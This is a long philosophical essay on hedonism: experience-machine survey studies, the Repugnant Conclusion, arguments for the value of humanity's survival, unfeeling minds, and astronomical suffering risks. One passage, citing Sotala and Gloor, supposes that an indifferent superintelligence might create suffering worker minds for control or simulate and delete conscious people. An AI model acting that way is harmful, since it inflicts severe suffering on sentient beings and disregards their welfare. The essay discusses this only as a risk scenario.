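The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and in the tank you would think they were really happening.

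Nozick expected us to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do things, not only to experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty. The third reason is that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. In a 1989 version, which made plugging in permanent, he added that we would not want our children to have happy lives that depended on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire their work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful.

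Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would service the experience machines if everybody plugged in. This is fair when one person is choosing, but if a whole civilisation plugged in, its survival would depend on the answer.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for this is that reality is good for its own sake. Even if most people refuse the machine, that doesn't prove reality is valuable, since they could be wrong. For decades, though, philosophers widely regarded the argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

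The argument is about what is good for the person who plugs in, so it doesn't directly test utilitarianism. A hedonistic utilitarian might refuse the machine because she could do more good outside it, for example by persuading two other people to plug in, which would produce two blissful lives instead of one.

### What people chose when researchers changed the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, reversed Nozick's question in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about their real lives. He told others that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, or that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

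In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original question to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Other students read about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris has to choose whether to spend the rest of his life in the machine or in reality, and will not remember choosing. These students had to say which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

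Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, again asked people about themselves. Each machine held one person, who would meet enhanced simulations of their favourite people. In a second version, the person's real family and friends had all entered their own machines already.

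| Scenario | Who answered | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | About 24 students | 46% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | About 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | About 80 students | 55% |
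| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 people online | 10% |
| Machine for one person (Weijers) | 140 people online | 42% |
| Same, with family and friends already in machines (Weijers) | 101 people online | 68% |

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they are in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine they are in a machine often want to stay there too. When he told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, and adds that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk.

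He didn't put Nozick's original question to his own students, so nobody can say exactly how much reversing it changed their answers. The groups were also tiny, and the 13% who chose reality over the machine in the prison version were three people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents that 13% as the general result for people already in a machine, which makes the effect look much larger than it was, because most people would want to avoid waking up in prison whatever they think of reality.

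*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) gives a better idea of the size of status quo bias by breaking the rise in support for the machine, from 16% to 55%, into steps. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions raised support by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added another 12, and so did splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Only this last change targeted only the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias. On these figures, status quo bias accounts for between 12 and 24 of the roughly 40 points. An earlier version of the experiment, in 2011, also found a difference of about 12 points from splitting the stranger's past.

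Many people also answered a different question from the one Nozick asked. About a third of those who refused his machine in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as fearing that the machine would break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers' training doesn't protect them from this mistake. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people either ignored part of the scenario or imagined things that weren't in it. One philosopher could not ignore their husband and son, although Nozick had said that nobody would need looking after.

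Some apparent status quo bias may be reasonable attachment to other people. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students were trying to avoid specific losses, since leaving the machine would mean starting again without anyone they knew. Weijers found support for this. When the scenario also put family and friends into their own machines, the share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68%. But the machine offered only simulations of these people, so many participants seem to have preferred simulated versions of the people they loved to a real world without those people.

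Status quo bias explains Rowland's result less well. Boris had spent half his life in each place, so neither was more familiar, yet 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. They would choose reality when happiness is equal and might choose the machine when it is far more enjoyable. The results of the two Boris studies roughly fit this pattern.

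A hedonist could answer that choosing reality in Rowland's version means giving up no pleasure. Someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would still choose the real life, in case they were wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem, and also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and their explanations weaken the second criticism. Only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

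The experience machine is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once thought, but the surveys aren't evidence for hedonism either. A person who gives up reality for a great deal of pleasure may still value reality, just as someone who sells a house for a million pounds doesn't think the house was worthless.

People also seem to object less to artificial happiness when it leaves them in the real world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, but 53% would accept a pill that changed how they felt without changing what they perceived. The pill is closer to what Pearce proposes. BLTC argues that raising people's normal mood need not draw them into fantasy worlds, and points out that the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives.

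None of these machines is much like hedonium, because they all offer an eventful imaginary life. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Kelly Inglis (2021) objected that people might plug in for the truth, beauty or philosophy they could find inside. She described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides only a constant heroin-like high, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% agreed. This is the closest test of opinion about hedonium, though some participants may have pictured boredom or addiction, which the scenario rules out, and her question involves a moral judgement as well as one about well-being.

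### Challenge, fun and the solved world

People who reject the pleasure machine often think it leaves out something specific. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human values, argues that value is complex, in that people care about many different things that don't reduce to happiness or any other single quantity. One of his examples is challenge. If people played computer games only for the rewards, making a game easier would always make it better, and the perfect game would be a screen that said "you win" forever.

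For Yudkowsky, a race is worth running only if the other runners are real, you could lose, and your own effort decides the result. Someone also has to experience it, so an unfeeling program that simulated trillions of races a second would be no substitute. But he thinks that if aliens offered us a cheap cure for cancer, we should take it, even if we would have enjoyed finding one ourselves. Once we have cured cancer, though, that task is over, so a civilisation that lasts for billions of years would need activities that are good to do, as well as good to have finished.

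He also argues that leaving out a single value could ruin the whole future. An AI that understood everything about human values except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores a difficulty for people who value challenge. In what he calls a solved world, technology can do every useful task better than people can, so nobody's effort is needed. Nozick had imagined something similar, a "result machine" that would bring about in the real world whatever you would have achieved yourself. He was most disturbed that his machines would live our lives for us.

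Bostrom thinks that pleasure would still count for a lot in a solved world, but he lists other things that could make life worth living. Experiences could be rich in understanding or beauty, people could do some activities for their own sake, and they could find purposes in their traditions and their ties to one another. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they choose a goal that rules out carrying the ball to the hole. It is harder to say whether a goal adopted for the sake of having one is as good as a real need. Yudkowsky's runner, for example, can really lose the race, but nothing terrible happens if he does.

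A hedonist could accept most of this as practical advice. Boredom is unpleasant, and people enjoy winning more when they might have lost, so a happy human future would contain plenty of challenges. But the hedonist would value those challenges only for how they feel. If engineers could build a mind that enjoyed the "you win" screen forever, as intensely as anyone has enjoyed anything, the hedonist would see no reason to give it a real game.

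Hedonists also need to explain why so many people disagree with them. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. We learn to want achievement and honesty because they usually make us happy, and we go on wanting them even when they don't. But people who refuse the machine seem to be knowingly turning down pleasure. To maintain that they are still seeking it, Silverstein has to appeal to desires they aren't aware of.

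Explaining where a value came from doesn't show that it is mistaken. Evolution presumably gave us both our liking for pleasure and our respect for achievement. A hedonist might reply that we feel directly that pleasure is good, but only judge that achievement is. This is probably the hedonist's best defence, but it shows only that pleasure is good, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom already accept.

How much it matters that an experience reflects reality may depend on the experience. BLTC contrasts a mathematician, who wants a proof to be true and not merely to feel elegant, with someone who finds a sculpture beautiful. If beauty depends only on the viewer, the person who admires the sculpture isn't mistaken, and a machine that made everything look more beautiful would not be deceiving anyone.

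Hedonists who care only about the total also have to ignore the order in which happiness comes. Imagine two civilisations that each last ten centuries. In one, happiness rises steadily from 1 to 10, and in the other it falls from 10 to 1, so both have a total of 55. Nozick thought most people would prefer a life that improved to one that declined, even if it contained somewhat less happiness. They might well feel the same about a civilisation. The hedonist cannot reply that people in the improving civilisation have more to look forward to, because the pleasure of looking forward is already included in the 55.

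### Haydn and the oyster

If only total pleasure counts, the oyster's life can be better than the human one if it lasts long enough, just as the Drab Eternity can be better than the Century of Ecstasy. Crisp's original version of the example compares the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, with an oyster whose pleasure is like that of floating drunk in a warm bath.

Suppose each year of Haydn's life scores 100 and each year of the oyster's scores 0.01. Haydn's 77 years come to 7,700. The oyster reaches the same total after 7,700 ÷ 0.01 = 770,000 years, and after that its total is higher.

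As long as the oyster's yearly score stays the same and is above zero, it eventually overtakes Haydn, and changing the scores only changes how long that takes. If the oyster's pleasure were ten times fainter, it would take 7.7 million years, and if Haydn's life were also a thousand times better, it would take 7.7 billion. With a score of exactly zero, the oyster would never overtake him, because for a hedonist a longer life adds value only through the pleasure it contains.

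A hedonist could still rank Haydn's life above the oyster's by counting repeated pleasures for less. If each of the oyster's years were worth 0.1% less than the year before, even an endless life would be worth only 10 in total. But the oyster does not get bored, and its millionth year feels just like its first. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is good because of how it feels has no reason to count the later years for less.

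Another way is to say that Haydn's pleasures are of a higher kind, which no amount of the oyster's could equal. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. Nozick complained that nobody had properly explained the difference between higher and lower pleasures, or whether enough of the lower could outweigh the higher.

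Drawing a sharp line between Haydn's life and the oyster's also raises a problem. A long series of lives could start with Haydn's and end with the oyster's, each very slightly less rich than the one before but a thousand times as long. Each step looks like an improvement, and if every step is one, the oyster has the best life of all. Anyone who prefers Haydn's life has to say that somewhere in the series, a barely noticeable loss of quality outweighs a thousandfold gain in length.

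A hedonist can also choose the oyster's life. Nobody can picture 770,000 years, so when we prefer Haydn's life, we may be underestimating how much pleasure the oyster's would contain. Rowland counts Crisp himself among the prominent hedonists, so Crisp evidently doesn't think the case refutes hedonism.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the same problem with people in place of years. Ten billion people whose lives each score 100 have a total of one trillion. A population of more than 100 trillion people, each scoring 0.01, would have a higher total, so a total utilitarian has to say it would be better, even though every life in it would be barely worth living.

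A civilisation deciding which minds to build could face this choice. One year as Haydn contains 10,000 times as much pleasure as one year as the oyster. If a mind like Haydn's took more than 10,000 times as much energy to run as the oyster's, a total utilitarian should build oysters. If it took less, they should build Haydns. Total utilitarianism values intense pleasure only for what it adds to the total, so the most efficient hedonium might be a small number of ecstatic minds or an enormous number of barely contented ones.

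Parfit showed that the conclusion also follows from judgements that many people who reject total utilitarianism would accept. If we start with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 and add ten billion more at 20, without harming anyone, this doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive. Bringing everybody to 61 then seems better, because it raises the average from 60 and removes the inequality. Twenty billion people at 61 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100, and repeating the two steps leads towards a vast population with lives barely worth living.

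Some philosophers have suggested judging a population by its average happiness instead of its total, but the average gives strange results when lives are bad. If a million people lived in agony at a happiness level of −100, adding a million more at −90 would raise the average to −95, so adding them would count as an improvement.

We could say that adding a life improves the world only if the life scores above some critical level, such as 5. Adding barely good lives would then make the world worse, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. But a thousand new people at 1 would count as −4 each, or −4,000 in total, while one new person in torment at −100 would count as −105. On this view, creating the person in torment would be better than creating the thousand people whose lives are barely good.

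People who think value is complex can say that the average and the total both matter, along with other things such as equality and achievement. This avoids the worst results of relying on one number, but somebody has to choose the weights, as with Goertzel's happiness, growth and choice. Parfit was drawn to the answer he gave about the Century of Ecstasy, that no quantity of lesser goods can equal the best things in life. On that view the smaller, happier population is still better than the larger one, but the long series of lives between Haydn and the oyster is a problem here too.

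Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), by Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists, argues that a theory shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the conclusion, partly because every known way of avoiding it has serious drawbacks. Not all 29 thought the conclusion was true. Their argument gives hedonists some comfort, but hedonists would still have to prefer the 100 trillion barely contented people to ten billion very happy ones.

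## Could the survival of intelligence matter for its own sake?

People can reject hedonism and still value survival only as a means. If knowledge and friendship matter as well as pleasure, minds should survive because nobody can know anything or have a friend without existing. Someone who values survival for its own sake thinks that the end of intelligence would be a further loss, beyond the loss of all the good things those minds would have had.

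Extinction would kill everybody, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think this isn't the only thing wrong with it. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, but others will outlive them. Total utilitarians think this matters because a vast number of people could live good lives in the future. Other philosophers think humanity is worth conserving for what it is.

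Most of those philosophers were writing about humans, and it isn't obvious that their arguments apply to other minds. An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Someone who values the survival of intelligence, human or not, has to object to final extinction but could accept terminal extinction if we left intelligent successors.

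### Why humanity might be worth keeping

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics didn't need a rule against extinction. Before modern technology, people could harm their neighbours but not the sea or the species. Moral rules then dealt with people who were alive at the same time, and everyone assumed that the human condition would stay much as it was. Jonas accepted that looking after nature is partly prudence, like not sawing off the branch we sit on. But he thought that this "we" includes all future people, and that the survival of the species is "more than a prudential duty".

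Jonas didn't think existing moral theory could explain this duty. Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, we should act only on principles that we could consistently want everyone to follow. Jonas noticed that this test assumes a community of rational agents exists, and that we can imagine such a community ending without contradiction. A generation could use up the planet, leave nobody after it, and still pass the test. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

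In a later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas tried to derive this from responsibility itself. Responsibility exists only while some beings can take it, so those who can take it now must make sure that others can later. Jonas wrote about human beings, but this argument would also cover machines or another species that could be responsible for what they did. Whether they would have to be conscious depends on what responsibility involves, since an unfeeling machine could keep its promises and repair any damage it caused but could not feel sorry.

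But Jonas's derivation doesn't make clear why responsibility has to continue, since a universe with nobody in it contains no neglected duties. The last generation would have done wrong only if it already had a duty to leave successors, which is what he set out to show.

Samuel Scheffler starts instead from what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another case, nobody dies early, but the whole species has become infertile. He thinks many people would find their lives much emptier, even though they would live just as long. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that will take decades would see little point in continuing, and novelists and musicians might lose motivation too.

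Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, developed this into an alternative to utilitarianism. According to a review by Hilary Greaves, he thinks utilitarians make concern for the future look as if it were entirely a matter of moral duty, which people fulfil out of sympathy. He gives four other kinds of reason:

- Reasons of interest: much of what we do would lose its point if nobody came after us.
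- Reasons of love: we care about humanity and want it to do well.
- Reasons of valuation: to value something, such as chamber music or a language, is partly to want it to last.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later people depend on us for a habitable planet, and we depend on them to give our projects a point.

Not all of these reasons give survival final value. Under the reason of interest, later generations matter because they are useful to us. Scheffler also wants human generations to continue in circumstances where people can flourish, not in just any condition. His reasons apply only to those who have the attachments. A superintelligence that had never cared about humans would have no such reason to keep us, though it might want successors of its own.

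Scheffler wrote that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue", and he had human generations in mind. Lawrence Crocker (2021) argues that, for Scheffler's own reasons, we would and should care about our successors even if they came from us in very unfamiliar ways. Artificial minds that carried on our science and loved our music might then count as such successors.

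Successors who felt nothing are harder to count as valuing anything. Scheffler describes valuing something as partly a readiness to feel emotions about it, such as grief when it is lost. By that description, machines without emotions could preserve every recording of Haydn but would not value the music.

Johann Frick makes the most direct case for final value in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has value in itself and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. He contrasts this with the view that we should ensure humanity's survival in order to have more happy lives. He compares humanity's value to that of things like species, natural wonders and great works of art. A person who values tigers wants them to continue to exist, but she doesn't have to want as many as possible or think that each additional tiger makes the world better. Similarly,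 Frick can regard extinction as terrible without having to prefer Parfit's enormous population of barely contented people.

He leaves open what counts as humanity surviving. *'Humanity'*, an essay on the subject, suggests that most people, when pressed, seem to mean something like a corporate body separate from its members, rather than simply all the humans alive. A university can replace all its students and remain the same university, so perhaps humanity could survive gradually replacing its humans with machines. An alien civilisation would not be a continuation of humanity, but it could still have final value if it had whatever makes humanity valuable, such as the ability to reason or make art.

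Frick's kind of argument is the easiest to extend to unconscious minds, because paintings and canyons can have final value without being conscious. But someone might reply that a painting matters only because somebody could look at it.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, whether or not they can think, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose a painting is worth 100 on some scale, and we could reuse its canvas for one worth 105. Someone who cares only about the amount of value should do so without regret, but Cohen would keep the old painting. A person can value a car until a better one comes along, but Cohen thought that nobody can cherish something that way.

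A review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for the bias. A thing can have personal value because of its relationship to someone, it can have particular value as the very thing it is, and we should accept some things as given instead of always trying to reshape them. The bias isn't absolute, so Cohen might give up the painting for one worth 500.

Cohen's bias towards conserving existing valuable things counts against turning people into hedonium, and against the painless replacement of unhappy minds that Goertzel's Joyous Growth would allow. It could also protect machine minds, once they existed and had value. But it protects particular valuable things, not intelligence in general. It gives no reason to bring minds to a lifeless galaxy, and it would count against converting a happy, short-lived civilisation into an unfeeling one that lasted for ever. It would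 protect an unfeeling civilisation that already existed only if that civilisation had value.

### Minds that feel neither pleasure nor pain

The unfeeling civilisation that lasts for a trillion years could be one of two very different places. Its members might be conscious, so that they see colours and think thoughts but never like or dislike anything. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans, after the *Star Trek* species, though Spock himself has some feelings. Alternatively, its members might be what philosophers call zombies, beings that function just like conscious ones but have no experience at all. (Bostrom's name for an advanced civilisation without consciousness is an "uninhabited society", and he replies to people who admire its fitness that fitness is not merit.)

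Declan Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes how Chalmers uses trolley cases to compare the moral status of zombies and Vulcans. Chalmers thinks a driver should switch a trolley away from one conscious human and onto a track with five zombies. He is tempted to say that we should destroy a planet of human-like zombies to save one conscious chicken, though he wavers. But he thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and monstrous to kill even one Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

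Chalmers concludes that Vulcans have moral status, which means we have to take their welfare into account. If he is right, a trillion years of Vulcan civilisation, unlike a trillion years of zombies, would contain a great many lives that matter in this way, and hedonists are wrong to count it as worth nothing.

Smithies agrees with Chalmers about zombies but not about Vulcans. Killing a Vulcan to shorten a commute would be monstrous, but so would destroying a rainforest for the same reason, and a rainforest has no welfare. So our horror at killing the Vulcan may show that Vulcans are valuable without showing that anything can be good or bad for them.

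Smithies imagines an alien called the Blob, which drifts around on the ocean floor. It sees something red and thinks "That is red", but it doesn't care whether it sees red things or whether it goes on existing. Smithies thinks that bringing the Blob more red things wouldn't benefit it and destroying it wouldn't harm it, because something can be good for a being only if it connects with what that being wants, and the Blob wants nothing.

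Vulcans seem different, because they pursue goals. Chalmers says they may want to advance science, help others or even raise a family. Smithies replies that if pursuing a goal were enough for wanting it, zombies would want things too, and we would lose our reason for leaving them out. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning on the radios. His urge explains what he does, but it doesn't give him any reason to do it.

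If Smithies is right, a civilisation that deflected asteroids for a trillion years without any feelings would be like the man with the radios, because its survival would not matter to anyone in it.

Chalmers could answer that the man with the radios is a poor model for a Vulcan. Smithies says that turning on a radio seems to the man neither pointless nor worthwhile, whereas a Vulcan scientist might judge that a cure for a disease is worth finding, and explain why. Perhaps this judgement gives her a reason to look for the cure even if she feels nothing about it. But a zombie scientist would give the same explanation, so Chalmers would have to say why it matters so much that the Vulcan's judgement is conscious.

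Our wishes about our own survival don't settle whether the survival of intelligence matters for its own sake. Many people would refuse an operation that removed all their conscious experience but left their behaviour unchanged, so they don't value merely behaving as before. But Smithies doubts that they value consciousness itself. They may value particular experiences, like enjoying a meal or thinking about philosophy. He would not care whether he spent a permanent coma hearing a single endless note or nothing at all.

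Smithies does allow that an unfeeling civilisation could have some value. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody ever saw either. Smithies agrees, and he also finds a conscious world better than a zombie one, other things being equal, and a world of unconscious living things better than rocks and dust. So the unfeeling civilisation could be good in the way that an unseen mountain range is good, which is roughly the kind of value that Frick gives to humanity. It is much harder to say how many happy lives one should give up for that kind of value.

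### A civilisation that suffers

Smithies borrows an example from Andrew Lee in which the only creature in the universe is conscious and feels nothing but pain. He compares this with a universe whose only creature is unconscious. He finds it awesome that consciousness has appeared at all, but thinks the suffering creature would be better off without it. Someone who values the survival of intelligence could have the same mixed reaction to a civilisation that lasted for a trillion years in misery.

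Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, count something as an s-risk only if it could cause severe suffering far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. A civilisation could contain that much suffering even if most of its people were happy. One published estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, more than eighty times the number of humans who have ever lived.

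Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome. In a *net* suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time, and in a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome, they do so across all of time.

Suppose we count each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −1. If 4 billion people in one era are happy and 6 billion are unhappy, the balance is −2 billion. If 9 billion people in the next era are happy and 1 billion are unhappy, the balance over both eras is +6 billion, and a classical utilitarian might accept the earlier misery for the sake of the later happiness. If the next era has the same balance as the first, the total is −4 billion, and by this count it would have been better if none of these people had existed. Someone whose only end-goal was survival would prefer even this future to an empty universe.

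Few people think about their own lives in that way. In a study that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered being bedridden or relying on a feeding tube worse than death. People may be bad at predicting how they would feel in such conditions, but some who are in them choose euthanasia. A civilisation is a harder case because its members can disagree, and ending it would kill those who wanted to live along with those who didn't.

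Hugh Desmond makes a similar point about species in *Future Human Success* (2023). Biologists have described ants as one of evolution's great success stories, but Desmond doubts that we would be tempted to call humanity a success if its population kept growing while people became more and more miserable. He admits that not everyone has felt this way, since people once thought it an ethical priority to have many descendants.

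A civilisation could cause suffering on this scale without meaning to. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, so a superintelligence that was indifferent to suffering might build worker minds that felt pain, if that was the most efficient way to control them. It might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. Shulman has argued, however, that even a weak tendency to benevolence could lead to more happiness than suffering, because more people would want to make hedonium than its painful equivalent. Sotala and Gloor reply that somebody might still create optimised suffering to extort concessions from those who care about it.

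#### Creating happy and unhappy lives

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to be miserable, but that nobody has a duty to create a child just because the child would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed part of it in a slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

The asymmetry makes a long future look much less attractive. If each new happy life counts for 0 and each new miserable life counts for −1, a future with a trillion happy people and one miserable person is worth −1, so an empty future is better. This may be partly why Frick, who defended the asymmetry in his doctoral dissertation, looks for the value of survival in humanity itself. If the prospect of happy lives gives us no reason to continue, we need another reason, strong enough to outweigh the miserable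 lives that any long future is likely to contain.

Neutrality about creating happy people is also difficult to state consistently. Suppose we could create Sam with a happy life that scores 50, create him with one that scores 80, or not create him. If either life would make the world exactly as good as it would be without him, the two must be equally good, which is absurd because Sam is happier in one than in the other.

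We could say instead that a world with Sam and a world without him can't be ranked against each other. But John Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick discusses, is that this kind of neutrality cancels out real losses. If we create Sam and take ten units of welfare from somebody else, the result may also count as neither better nor worse, even though that person is worse off and nobody has gained in a way that is supposed to count.

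Negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering. For them, no universe is better than an empty one, because it contains no suffering. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Many philosophers treat this as a refutation.

Threshold negative utilitarianism is a seemingly milder view, on which happiness can make up for ordinary pains but not for suffering as bad as torture. But in a large enough future, it leads to much the same conclusion. Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be at least 10^16 more human lives. If only one in a billion included torture, that would be ten million lives with suffering that no amount of happiness could make up for.

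Rejecting negative utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen argues from plausible-seeming principles that some suffering is too deep for any amount of well-being to compensate for. One of his premises is that we should reject a reversed Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast number of slightly bad lives is worse than a smaller population in agony. Someone who can't believe the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion may well find the reversed one hard to believe too.

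Some thinkers in the Epicurean and Buddhist traditions have regarded happiness as simply the absence of suffering. On this view, pleasure is useful because it distracts us from pain and craving, but it has no value of its own. A civilisation of Vulcans, who can't crave anything, would be as good as a blissful one, and neither would be better than an empty universe.

#### Could the misery end?

Someone who wants the suffering civilisation to survive can say that its misery need not be permanent. While intelligent beings exist, they might find a way to end their suffering, but nobody can reverse extinction. (For the same reason, some people would put off any decision that can't be undone.)

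The historical evidence for this reply is mixed. Industrial machines reduced the demand for slaves, but earlier improvements in ships had made the transatlantic slave trade possible. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and factory farming is a product of modern technology. An optimist cited by Sotala and Gloor thinks that people who cause such suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy", and would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. But this would reduce suffering only where the kinder option was also more efficient.

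It also matters who can change things. If worker minds are suffering under an indifferent superintelligence, intelligence has survived, but the workers can't improve their lives and the superintelligence has no wish to. And the reply doesn't apply to a pan-generational outcome, in which things by definition never improve enough to make up for the misery.

Even where the reply works, it treats survival as a means, because the miserable years are worth enduring only for the better ones that might follow. Sotala and Gloor would rather avoid choosing between extinction and astronomical suffering where possible. They recommend looking for ways to reduce the risk of either one without increasing the risk of the other, since people who disagree about which is worse could support them.

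### What people think extinction would cost

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that killed 99% of people, and a nuclear war that killed everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that killed everyone would end humanity's future.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed 100%. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

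Some participants read a version in which the catastrophe killed zebras, and others read one in which it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the "utopia" version, humanity would go on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression and much happier people. Even the catastrophe that killed 80% would only delay this future. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

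| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to prevent extinction or who see it as their main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

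Parfit was right about most people's unprompted answers. The pattern was similar in the British sample (1,251 people) and the American one (855), although the rise for sterility in the US was small enough that it could have been chance. The last column comes from only 71 people, all of whom had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

Reminding people that the future could be long persuaded many of them that extinction was uniquely bad, and describing a very good future persuaded many more. This suggests that people value survival largely for what it makes possible. But participants who read about the utopia, unlike those given the reminder, were also told that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so some of the increase may be due to that loss and not to the promise of happiness. Schubert and colleagues also never described a future that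 was long but miserable or unfeeling, so their participants didn't have to choose between survival and happiness.

The zebra result may be the best evidence that people care about the survival of a species for its own sake. British participants were almost twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad for zebras as for humans, though presumably none of them expected zebras to create a far better future. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus less on individual victims when those victims are animals. If so, people may be bothered by the loss of the species itself, which is close to Frick's view of humanity.

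The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, some of whom may have preferred extinction to a world with few survivors. They leave out a third of the Oxford students who received no extra information. Including everyone in the British sample lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 77% to 67% in the utopia condition, and from 23% to 19% among those who received no extra information.

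Few people seem to reason like total utilitarians. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

The reasons people give for opposing extinction are closer to those of Jonas and Cohen. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of people in three surveys in the US and China thought human extinction within about a century would be bad, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average,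 people thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless. But when Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

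## Can minds that are always happy still learn, act and stay alive?

Almost nobody who wants intelligence to survive would object to the survivors being happy, as long as they could look after themselves. Hedonium could not look after itself, but a mind would not have to be made of hedonium to feel good all the time. Whether such a mind would notice a fire, remember what caused it and be motivated to put it out depends on what pleasure and pain do for animals.

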